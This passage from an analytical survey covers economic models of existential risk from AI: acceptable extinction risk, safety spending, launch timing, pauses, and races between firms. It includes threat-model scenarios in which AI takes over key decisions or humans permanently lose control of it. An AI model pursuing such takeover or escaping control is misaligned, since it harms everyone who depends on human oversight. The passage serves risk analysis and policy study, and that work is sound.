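The planner in the first model knows the yearly risk exactly. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, which still averages 1%. Each year of survival is then evidence that the AI is safe. If γ is 2, the planner should stop after 5 years instead of 4.5. If γ is 1, the planner should never stop, because the estimated risk falls faster than the value of life rises. There is then a 50% chance that the AI eventually kills everyone.

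Jones's planner also can't study the AI before launching it. In the richer model with γ at 2, a one-time risk of 10% is too high to accept because launching at once would lower expected welfare by about 5%. But if a free one-year study could show whether the AI would be fatal, waiting for the result and launching only a safe AI would raise expected welfare by about 4%. A risk above Jones's limit is therefore a reason not to launch yet, but not necessarily a reason to give up the technology.

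The first model also assumes that growth ends when the planner switches the AI off. In Tom Houlden's extension of the paper, also called *The AI Dilemma*, consumption keeps growing by 2% a year afterwards. People then give up less by stopping, and would lose a better future if they went extinct. In a case with γ close to 1, this shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In another case, the AI is no longer worth running at all.

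A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreements between rich and poor. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8%. This assumes that the poor would share fully in the growth, but the owners of the AI might prevent that.

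The formula also gives life a negative value for anyone who consumes less than one seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, implying that they would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living. Jones's starting value describes an average American, so the model is a poor guide to how much risk the whole world should accept.

### A model that accepts almost no risk

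Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps:

- p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human survival from the start.
- p₄ is the chance that goals which were good at first later go wrong, and that the AI doesn't correct them.

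The chance of catastrophe is then:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If the four probabilities are 80%, 50%, 30% and 30%, for example, the chance of immediate catastrophe is 12% and the chance of a later one is 8.4%. Jones's richer model leaves out later catastrophes. One could happen if, for instance, an AI promoting economic growth failed to respond to a pollutant whose danger became clear only after decades.

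Growiec and Prettner then ask which risks a planner should accept if AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the limits are:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45% | about 1 in 87,000 |
| Earliest acceptable date, if extinction is certain | after 42 years | after 379 years |

If the danger keeps growing as people become richer, a planner with a γ of 2 should never develop the AI. The paper also reports that this planner could accept a 30% risk of immediate extinction and a further 30% risk later, if the second risk were at least 1,785 years away. That cannot be right, because the immediate risk alone is far above the limit of 1 in 87,000.

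In both models, γ matters more than the exact speed of growth, and a planner with a γ of 1 should take enormous risks. But if γ is 2, the acceptable risk is thousands of times higher in Jones's working paper than in Growiec and Prettner's model, mainly because the two value life differently. Growiec and Prettner measure utility from the minimum consumption that people need to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If γ is 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion, compared with $250,000 in Jones's model. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's model, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 7.8%.

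Jones's starting point undervalues the lives of the poor, while Growiec and Prettner's implies that people would pay almost anything for slightly more safety, which they don't. The limit of 1 in 87,000 therefore mainly reflects an implausible value of life. A limit of a few per cent is easier to defend for people in rich countries, as long as γ is around 2 and AI doesn't greatly lengthen lives.

Longer lives are the other important difference. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI would be more attractive if it cured diseases, but they leave this out of their main results. They point out that AI could also make other disasters more likely, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

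They also doubt that a planner with average preferences will make the decision. The leaders of a few AI companies may decide instead, and their past success in business suggests they are less risk-averse than most people. The results for γ = 1 may then better forecast what will happen without being a better guide to what society should accept.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If someone is going to develop the AI anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, this would justify spending 5–10% of income a year if the money removed the whole risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly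 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population.

Growiec and Prettner get much larger figures for removing the whole risk. With γ at 1 and 30% growth, people should be willing to permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it seems, because at that growth rate their consumption would return to today's level within seven years.

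Real spending would remove only part of the risk, so Jones built a model that includes its effectiveness. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Further spending achieves less and less. The model gives no value to future generations, and recommends these amounts each year until the danger arrives:

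| Case | Recommended share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as in one generation of today's size | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers, including risks between 0 and 2%. Recommended spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an article by Gilson (2026), Jones said the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year.

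The model's spending recommendations appear much too high. In the main case, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $85,000. The model recommends this spending because it includes only one year of lost consumption, although the spending continues for ten. When all ten years are included, the recommended spending in the main case is zero. It is about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, which was the median answer to one question in a survey of AI researchers.

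Whether spending is justified then depends mainly on how much the first few billion dollars would achieve. In the main case, Jones assumes they would achieve fairly little. On Shulman and Thornley's estimates, their prevention programme would reduce risk more than 20 times as much per dollar as spending does in Jones's main case, although it also covers nuclear war and pandemics. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme would be worth $10,000 per person and cost about $1,200. If AI safety research is anywhere near as effective, which nobody has measured, a government could justify spending far more on it even at a 1% risk.

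## When is waiting the riskier choice?

In the running example, a society that studies the new technology before using it gives up some benefit, but everyone is still alive when the results arrive. Waiting does more harm if people are in danger in the meantime. Patients die of a disease while regulators test a risky treatment for it, and a world with nuclear weapons could have a nuclear war in any year. State risk is the danger that accumulates while people remain in such a situation. Transition risk is the one-time danger of moving to a new situation. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and much of the later work on it concerns AI.

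### The best moment to launch

Suppose a new technology would end an existing danger for good, but launching it today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Safety research lowers this launch risk, p, at a proportional rate s, so after t years p = 0.2 × e^(−st). Until the launch, people face a background hazard of h a year. To arrive safely, they have to survive both the wait and the launch:

chance of a safe arrival = e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

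Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of sp a year. It also exposes people to the hazard h, which makes a difference only in the 1 − p of cases where the launch would have gone well. At the best moment, the gain and the loss are equal:

sp = h(1 − p), so p = h / (s + h)

If the launch risk is already below this level, there is no reason to wait. Damon Binder published a minimal model of this kind in 2021, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

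The answer depends heavily on the hazard h. A person with 40 years left to live on average faces a hazard of about 2.5% a year. If the launch risk halves every five years (s ≈ 0.139), that person should want the launch once the risk has fallen to 15%, after about 2 years. Humanity as a whole might face a hazard of 0.1% a year, in which case the launch should wait about 24 years for the sake of humanity's survival, until the risk is 0.7%.

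| Delay | Launch risk | Average person's chance of a safe arrival | Humanity's chance of a safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 years | 15% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 years | 5% | 74% | 94% |
| 24 years | 0.7% | 54% | 97% |
| 50 years | 0.02% | 29% | 95% |

Waiting 24 years would make humanity much safer, but nearly half of the people alive today would die before the launch. Most disagreement about waiting is about which of these effects matters.

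The hazard to humanity could be well below 0.1% a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the risk from natural causes at 0.0001% a year and from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century. If the total were 0.001% a year, the best delay in the example would be 57 years. These figures leave out newer dangers such as engineered pandemics, which could make the hazard much higher.

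The best length of wait also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the launch risk, and it is longest at intermediate speeds. If the risk halved only every seven years, the average person should not wait, because they would be more likely to die during the wait than to benefit from the extra safety. If it halved every month, they should wait about six months, since the work would soon be done.

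### The interests of people alive today

Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

The simplest version of the argument is a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

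(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The 97% threshold is much higher than Jones's limits for a technology that halves the death rate, because superintelligence would multiply remaining life by 35. The threshold would still be 95% if the new medicine took 20 years to arrive, but it would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. The 97% figure therefore depends on AI nearly ending death from ageing.

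When people can wait for safety research, Bostrom's rule is nearly the same as the one above. They should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the proportional rate at which research lowers the risk. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
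|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 28 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In the case with a 9.4-year delay, the launch goes ahead with a 19% risk of killing everyone. By then, people would lose more through ordinary deaths during another year of research than they would gain from the lower risk.

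Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. At 3% a year, it lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the centuries of extra life count for less while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life today, discounting shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because people are impatient for the better life to begin. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less the more years they already expect. A typical estimate of this effect raises the wait from 6.7 years to a little over 8.

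People of different ages have conflicting interests in when to launch. In the first example, where the launch risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, someone with a life expectancy of 60 more years should want to wait about 4.5 years. Someone with a life expectancy of 10 more years should want to launch immediately, even if the risk were 40%. Bostrom adds that sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

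An effective treatment for ageing would change these results, whether or not AI helped to find it. If people expected deaths from ageing to fall by 90% within five years, they would expect a 50-year wait to lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now. Medical research can therefore make waiting less deadly. Bostrom includes such cases only as variations on the main model and does not estimate how likely they are.

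### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research will probably progress faster at some stages than others. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers have to work with weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months after the system exists, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

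Bostrom's analysis favours a pause after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. In his scenarios, the best pause usually lasts a few months to a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach this productive period sooner. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

If only existing people count, the timing rule implies that the pause should be short. At a launch risk of 20%, waiting helps the average person as long as research cuts the risk by more than about 10% a year. At a risk of 5%, research has to cut it by 38% a year, and few fields keep up such progress for long.

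The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first where the system's risk lies between 1% and 99%, and researchers give it a new test each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause in AI development could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If chips keep improving during the pause, AI may advance more abruptly afterwards. A temporary pause could also become permanent. For reasons like these, Bostrom says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

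### What counting only the living leaves out

Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* reached a very different conclusion because it counted everyone who might ever live, including people in distant galaxies. Delay loses an enormous number of these possible lives, but extinction loses all of them. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the answer changes from a few years to millions depending on whether future people are counted.

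In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for working out the case for existing people first and leaving the rest for later, when AI companies may already be making the decision. Häggström suspects that readers will take the paper as support for rushing, while Bostrom can reply that it recommends nothing. He also notes that in some of Bostrom's cases the best choice is to launch immediately at a 95% risk. In the basic formula, however, this happens only if research would lower the risk by less than about 0.06% a year.

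Häggström's objection about consent is harder to answer. The models calculate what would be good for people whether or not they agree, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Häggström expects that most people would be appalled by even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

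Other critics point to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. Under the simple model, killing 97% of people would then be worthwhile if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about the future should consider a 97% chance of extinction even worse, because after the killing, the survivors could have children and rebuild.

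Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and does not make such a risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and that a lottery in which a few people win very long lives would be extremely unequal. These are good reasons not to treat the two cases as equivalent, but they do not fully answer the critics, because large risks, such as the 19% in the example above, are also acceptable under the more detailed models.

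Besides their own years of life, people also care about their children living well, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because love for grandchildren is a reason to wait and love for grandparents is a reason to hurry. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. On the distant future, he told critics that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future generations, and that the interests of existing people may be one part of a broader moral view.

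Valuing humanity's survival in itself would justify a much longer wait, even if existing people still get a lot of weight. If the planner in the first example cares equally about the average person's chance of a safe arrival and humanity's, the best delay is 6.6 years instead of 2. If humanity's survival gets 90% of the weight, the best delay is about 17 years. These weights are arbitrary, but the short delays clearly depend on giving humanity's survival almost no value of its own.

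### When faster progress shortens a dangerous period

Waiting can also be dangerous for humanity as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that economists often wrongly assume stagnation is perfectly safe. If some existing technology is dangerous, further progress may lead to a safer world, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero. They set out the mathematics in an earlier version of the paper (2024).

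Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly hazard at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. Adding up the hazard over all levels gives the cumulative risk, X:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA, and the chance of survival is e^(−X)

Faster progress lowers X by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. For example, suppose humanity faces a hazard of 0.1% a year for the next 50 years and 0.3% a year for the 50 years after that, and is then safe. X is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, X is halved and the chance of survival rises to 90%. If technology stops at today's level, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year forever and humanity eventually goes extinct. After 200 years, the total risk from stopping equals the risk of going through the whole period at the original speed.

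People living through the faster version might think it was a mistake. Going faster roughly doubles the risk over the first 50 years, from 5% to 10%, because the more dangerous period arrives sooner. The benefit comes later, when humanity is safe instead of facing a 0.3% risk each year for another 50 years.

This argument requires the hazard to fall eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because richer societies spend more on safety, for the same reasons that they accept less risk in Jones's model. Risk may then rise and later fall as a society grows richer, as some kinds of pollution have. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if relative risk aversion, γ, is above 1. In a simulation with γ at 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1% today, that chance is about 65%.

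Speed helps only slightly in this simulation. Jumping ten years ahead avoids a cumulative risk of about 1.1% and raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. If the jump also made a one-time launch more than about 1.1 percentage points riskier, it would do more harm than good. In the first timing example, launching immediately instead of after ten years raises the launch risk by 15 percentage points.

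The two models differ mainly in what makes people safer. In the timing model, safety increases with years of research, so a society that launches sooner is less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model instead ties safety to the level of technology, so a society that advances faster becomes safer sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speeding up dangerous technologies without speeding up protection can make society less safe. In one of their examples, protection improves on a fixed schedule, and advancing technology fast enough makes catastrophe certain.

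They also assume that governments spend the right amount on safety, although Shulman and Thornley's estimates suggest that governments spend far too little. The result is a reason not to slow all technology at once, but it is compatible with strict rules on particular dangers. In the model, growth reduces risk partly because it makes such rules strict sooner.

### When speed adds danger of its own

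The argument changes if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from living with them. If each new discovery carries a fixed risk, making the same discoveries sooner doesn't change the total transition risk, and only giving up some of them would lower it. But if hurrying causes more mistakes, faster progress increases the total risk.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stretch of technology during which the state risk is 0.1% a year. The table adds up the risks for different speeds. In one case the transition risk is 5% at any speed. In the other it is also 5% if the passage takes 50 years, but doubles each time the duration is halved:

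| Years taken | State risk | Total if the transition risk is fixed | Total if speed makes the transition riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 200 | 20% | 25% | 21% |

Moving faster is always safer if the transition risk is fixed, but if speed makes the transition riskier, the safest speed is somewhere in the middle. Similarly, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in their 2025 version, in a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), that the safest growth rate may be limited but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that caution should mean steering rather than braking. That doesn't follow, because an economy growing faster than the safest rate would reduce its risk by slowing down.

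Good policy can make faster development less dangerous. In the 2024 version, governments respond to faster development by taking more precautions, and some precautions protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for instance, costs the same however many laboratories there are. Faster development can then lower the total risk even if it makes each experiment somewhat more dangerous. But laboratories also need their own precautions, such as safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overstates how far precautions can be shared.

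### What a pause would achieve

Houlden's extension of Jones also includes pauses. In one case, AI brings growth of 30% a year and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Houlden found that the pause raised welfare, by up to 3.3%, only if γ was close to 1 and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise, the pause reduced welfare slightly by delaying the benefits of growth.

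Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of the pause. In the published results, the best choice was a 5-year pause in one case, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause in another, which lowers it to 0.27%. For people with a higher γ, the best choice in those results was not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these figures: it could return a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in more cases.

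The results for the six-month pause also seem too pessimistic. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 2% and the larger reduction in risk, Houlden's assumptions imply that the pause raises welfare by about 0.2%. At that γ, people lose little by waiting for faster growth.

Gan asks how much danger each month of a pause removes. The scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in nearly everything. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI for good is 75%. Some of the danger comes from running the current model and some from building stronger ones. A pause stops only the second kind, but it gives researchers time to make every later model safer. If development afterwards continues as it would have done, the reduction in cumulative risk from a short pause is, per month:

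m × A − w

Here m is the rate at which safety research reduces all later danger, A is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the monthly risk of running the current model. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, where 1.386 is the cumulative risk that corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start would have these effects, depending on what the laboratory does with its computing power:

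| Use of the 12 months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| All computing power serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 40% |
| Computing power for developing stronger models goes to safety research | 15% |

The 75% and 40% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match them. The 15% is therefore extrapolated from the project's opinion about how much a pause would help. If safety research achieved nothing, m would be zero and any pause would only add danger.

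Pausing becomes less useful as development goes on. With safety research at its usual level, a pause after month 15.9 adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left to make safer. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late. Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better only if stronger models both make safety research more productive and make earlier findings out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. In this scenario, the timing of the pause matters much less than having one.

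A regulator might want to promise limits on both the monthly risk and the delay. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research. If all computing power went to safety, research could halve the danger about every three months, so making the model safe enough would take at least 17 months. Gan limits the delay to 12 months, an estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up, and with that delay the whole process can last up to 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

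## What happens when several parties experiment at once?

So far, we have assumed that a single society makes the choice, bears the losses and receives the benefits. When countries or companies choose separately, each can learn from the others' trials, which leads to too little experimentation because each would rather wait for someone else's results. One party's disaster can also harm all of them, which leads to too much experimentation because the party running the trial bears only part of the harm.

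Suppose two countries each decide this year, once and for all, whether to try the new technology. The table shows their payoffs in two situations:

- **Shared results:** the trial is harmless, but there is only an 8% chance that the technology is good. If either country tries it, both can use the results.
- **Shared disaster:** there is a 40% chance that the technology is good, and only a country that tries it can use it later. Each trial has a 20% chance of ending all later payoffs in both countries.

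| | Shared results | Shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country tries | 10 each | 10 each |
| One country tries | 9.9 for that country, 10.7 for the other | 10.9 for that country, 8.2 for the other |
| Both countries try | 9.9 each | 8.9 each |

When the countries share results, neither tries the technology, because a trial would lower its own payoff. Yet a single trial would raise their combined payoff from 20 to 20.6. The country that only watched would gain enough to compensate the other for its loss.

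If a disaster would hit both countries, each does better by trying the technology, whatever the other does. So both try it and end up with 8.9 each, although each would have 10 if neither tried it. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither country can gain by changing only its own choice.

### Waiting for others to go first

Keller and colleagues also apply their good-news model, in which one success proves that a technology is good, to several users, such as health authorities that see the results of one another's drug trials. If N authorities cooperate, a success for one benefits them all, so the benefit of learning is N times as large. They should give up when:

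s − gp = Nλp(g − s)/r, so p = rs / (rg + Nλ(g − s))

With the earlier numbers, cooperating groups should persist for longer than a single authority:

| Number of authorities cooperating | Probability at which they give up | Good drugs dropped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 14% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If the authorities don't cooperate and all follow the same strategy, they give up at 8.7% no matter how many there are, so ten of them drop as many good drugs as a single authority would. They also learn more slowly than a cooperating group, because each holds back some of its own trials and relies on the others'.

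The economists Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris had found a partial remedy in 1999, in a model where news arrives gradually. One party may experiment for longer because good results would encourage others to experiment, and it could then learn from their results. This doesn't happen in Keller and colleagues' model, because nothing is left to learn after one success. Taking turns helps there, and the parties learn faster when they share the experimenting more evenly.

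Keeping results private can also increase experimentation, sometimes from too little to too much. Renault and colleagues study two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player who keeps using the risky option may have had a success, so the other stays more hopeful and tries again. Each may even continue partly to make the other think it has succeeded. In equilibria where nobody chooses at random, the players make between one and two times as many unsuccessful trials as would be best for them jointly.

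When everyone can see the results, whether the threat of retaliation can prevent free-riding depends on how those results arrive. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner et al., 2019) shows that parties can cooperate efficiently if their payoffs fluctuate continuously and they can respond to one another's past behaviour. But when trials happen in separate turns and one success settles the question, Renault and colleagues find that two players with public results never make more unsuccessful trials than one player would.

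### Generations that share the danger

*Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) combines both problems in one model. Each generation lives for two periods and decides while young whether to use a risky technology. The young get a benefit b from using it. If the technology is dangerous, each use has a chance λ of causing a temporary catastrophe that lowers the payoff of everyone alive by 1, including the old, who get no benefit. After a catastrophe, everyone knows the technology is dangerous and stops using it.

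Let μ be the probability that the technology is dangerous. A generation that ignored the future would use it if b was greater than μλ, the expected damage to itself. But what the next generation will do also matters, and can favor either using the technology or avoiding it.

Suppose b is 0.2, λ is 50% and the next period counts 0.9 times as much as the current one. At μ = 50%, using the technology brings a benefit of 0.2 and expected damage of 0.25, so using it seems not worthwhile. But suppose the next generation will use it anyway unless there is a catastrophe first. Then using it now halves the expected damage in old age, from 0.225 to 0.113, because a catastrophe now would stop the next generation from using it. This reduction and the benefit together outweigh the expected damage now, so the young use the technology.

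At μ = 30%, the technology's benefit of 0.2 exceeds its expected damage of 0.15. But if the next generation will use the technology only after seeing a harmless trial, trying it now also exposes the young to expected damage of 0.068 in their old age. They therefore hold back, even though they would gain in the current period.

Because each generation's best choice depends on what it expects of the next, there are many equilibria. In each, generations use the technology if μ is below some limit, and the limit can lie anywhere between:

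b / (λ(1 + d(1 − λ))) and b / (λ(1 − dλ))

Here d is the discount factor. The lower formula holds for the values used here, though other values can require a higher minimum. A planner who cared about all generations would choose one limit:

| Discount factor | Limits that generations might use | Planner's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% to 53% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 28% to 73% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 27% to 79% | 93% |

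At 0.5, every equilibrium involves too much experimentation, because the young ignore the harm to the old. At 0.99, every equilibrium involves too little, because the planner would try even a technology that is probably dangerous, since a catastrophe is temporary and a good technology would benefit every later generation. At 0.9, there could be too much experimentation, too little or exactly the right amount, depending on what the generations expect of one another.

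Giving the old an equal vote always leads to too little experimentation, because the old share the danger but get none of the benefit. At a discount factor of 0.5, the planner's choice can be an equilibrium if the young have about 68% of the political power.

If the damage is permanent, the young no longer hurry to use the technology before the next generation does, because a catastrophe now would also harm them when they are old. They may still use it too much, because each generation counts the damage only for its own lifetime. At a discount factor of 0.9, the equilibrium limits run from 17% to 28%, while the planner's limit falls to 10%.

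### When everyone means well

Parties can take too many risks even if all of them care only about the common good. Suppose a step is harmful, and each of five parties has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any one of them can take the step alone, the chance that somebody does is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts on its most optimistic member's judgement, which tends to be too favourable even if the members are right on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

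In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few "could do little harm" and imported some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the design of the hydrogen bomb. At most a few governments are thought to have known the design before then, and all of them had kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake.

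Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They suggest several ways to apply it:

- **Discussion:** the parties share their evidence and reasoning. But this can be slow, the parties may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may itself be the dangerous step.
- **Allowing for the curse:** each party asks how good the step would be if everyone else had judged it harmful, since only then does its own decision matter. In one example, the true value of a step and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. Two parties should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on one above 1. A single party can act on any positive estimate.
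- **Deference:** a party follows the group on moral grounds, even if it still thinks the group is wrong.

A majority vote would cut the chance of a mistake in the five-party example from 41% to 0.9%. This assumes the errors are independent. If all five parties relied on the same faulty study, they would make the same mistake, and neither a vote nor the other remedies would help much.

The bias reverses when any party can block a step. If a treaty needs all five parties to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, the treaty fails 41% of the time. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this kind of veto. Giving everyone a veto over a dangerous technology therefore makes a reckless release much less likely, but also makes a beneficial technology more likely to be blocked. A safety agreement that needs everyone's consent is also more likely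 to be blocked.

### Two firms racing ahead of safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research raises the level of technology that people can use safely, at a fixed rate slower than the firms' full speed. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is above this safety threshold. It would end both firms' profits for good, and the risk can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold.

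The firms can race, meaning that both always go at full speed, or pace, meaning that they stay level with the threshold. Let v be the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose v is a half, α is 12% and β is 6%, and that any technology above the threshold carries the same yearly hazard:

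| Yearly hazard above the threshold | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Below 3% | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 3% to 6% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − v)α | Above 6% | Pacing only |

The firms' profits grow by 6% a year if both race and by 3% if both pace. A yearly hazard of 3% cancels this advantage, so if the hazard is lower, even the firms prefer that both race.

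When the hazard is between 3% and 6%, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. At 4.5%, pacing together is worth about 20% more to each firm than racing. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless will still race, because slowing down would give up its lead for only a brief period of safety.

Above 6%, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is slightly ahead can remove the danger for a while by slowing down to the threshold, and this is worth more than the 6 percentage points of profit growth it gives up each year, even if its rival keeps racing.

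Greater danger can therefore make a disaster less likely. At a hazard of 2.5%, the firms race and have a 39% chance of disaster within 20 years. At 7%, firms that start at the threshold can pace without danger. Faster safety research also favours restraint, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety progressed at 80% of the firms' full speed, the limits would fall from 3% and 6% to 1.2% and 2.4%.

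Pacing is harder if the leader is already far above the threshold. Safety would then take so long to catch up, with the danger continuing in the meantime, that the leader may prefer to keep racing.

Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm develops technology internally for a fixed time before releasing it, and its rival can't see the technology until then. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore build up a lead before the other responds. In the example, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 8.5 years at a hazard of 4.5%, 2.3 years at 3.5%, and only about five months at 3.1%. Letting outside evaluators see unreleased technology shortens the delay, so firms may gain by agreeing to it.

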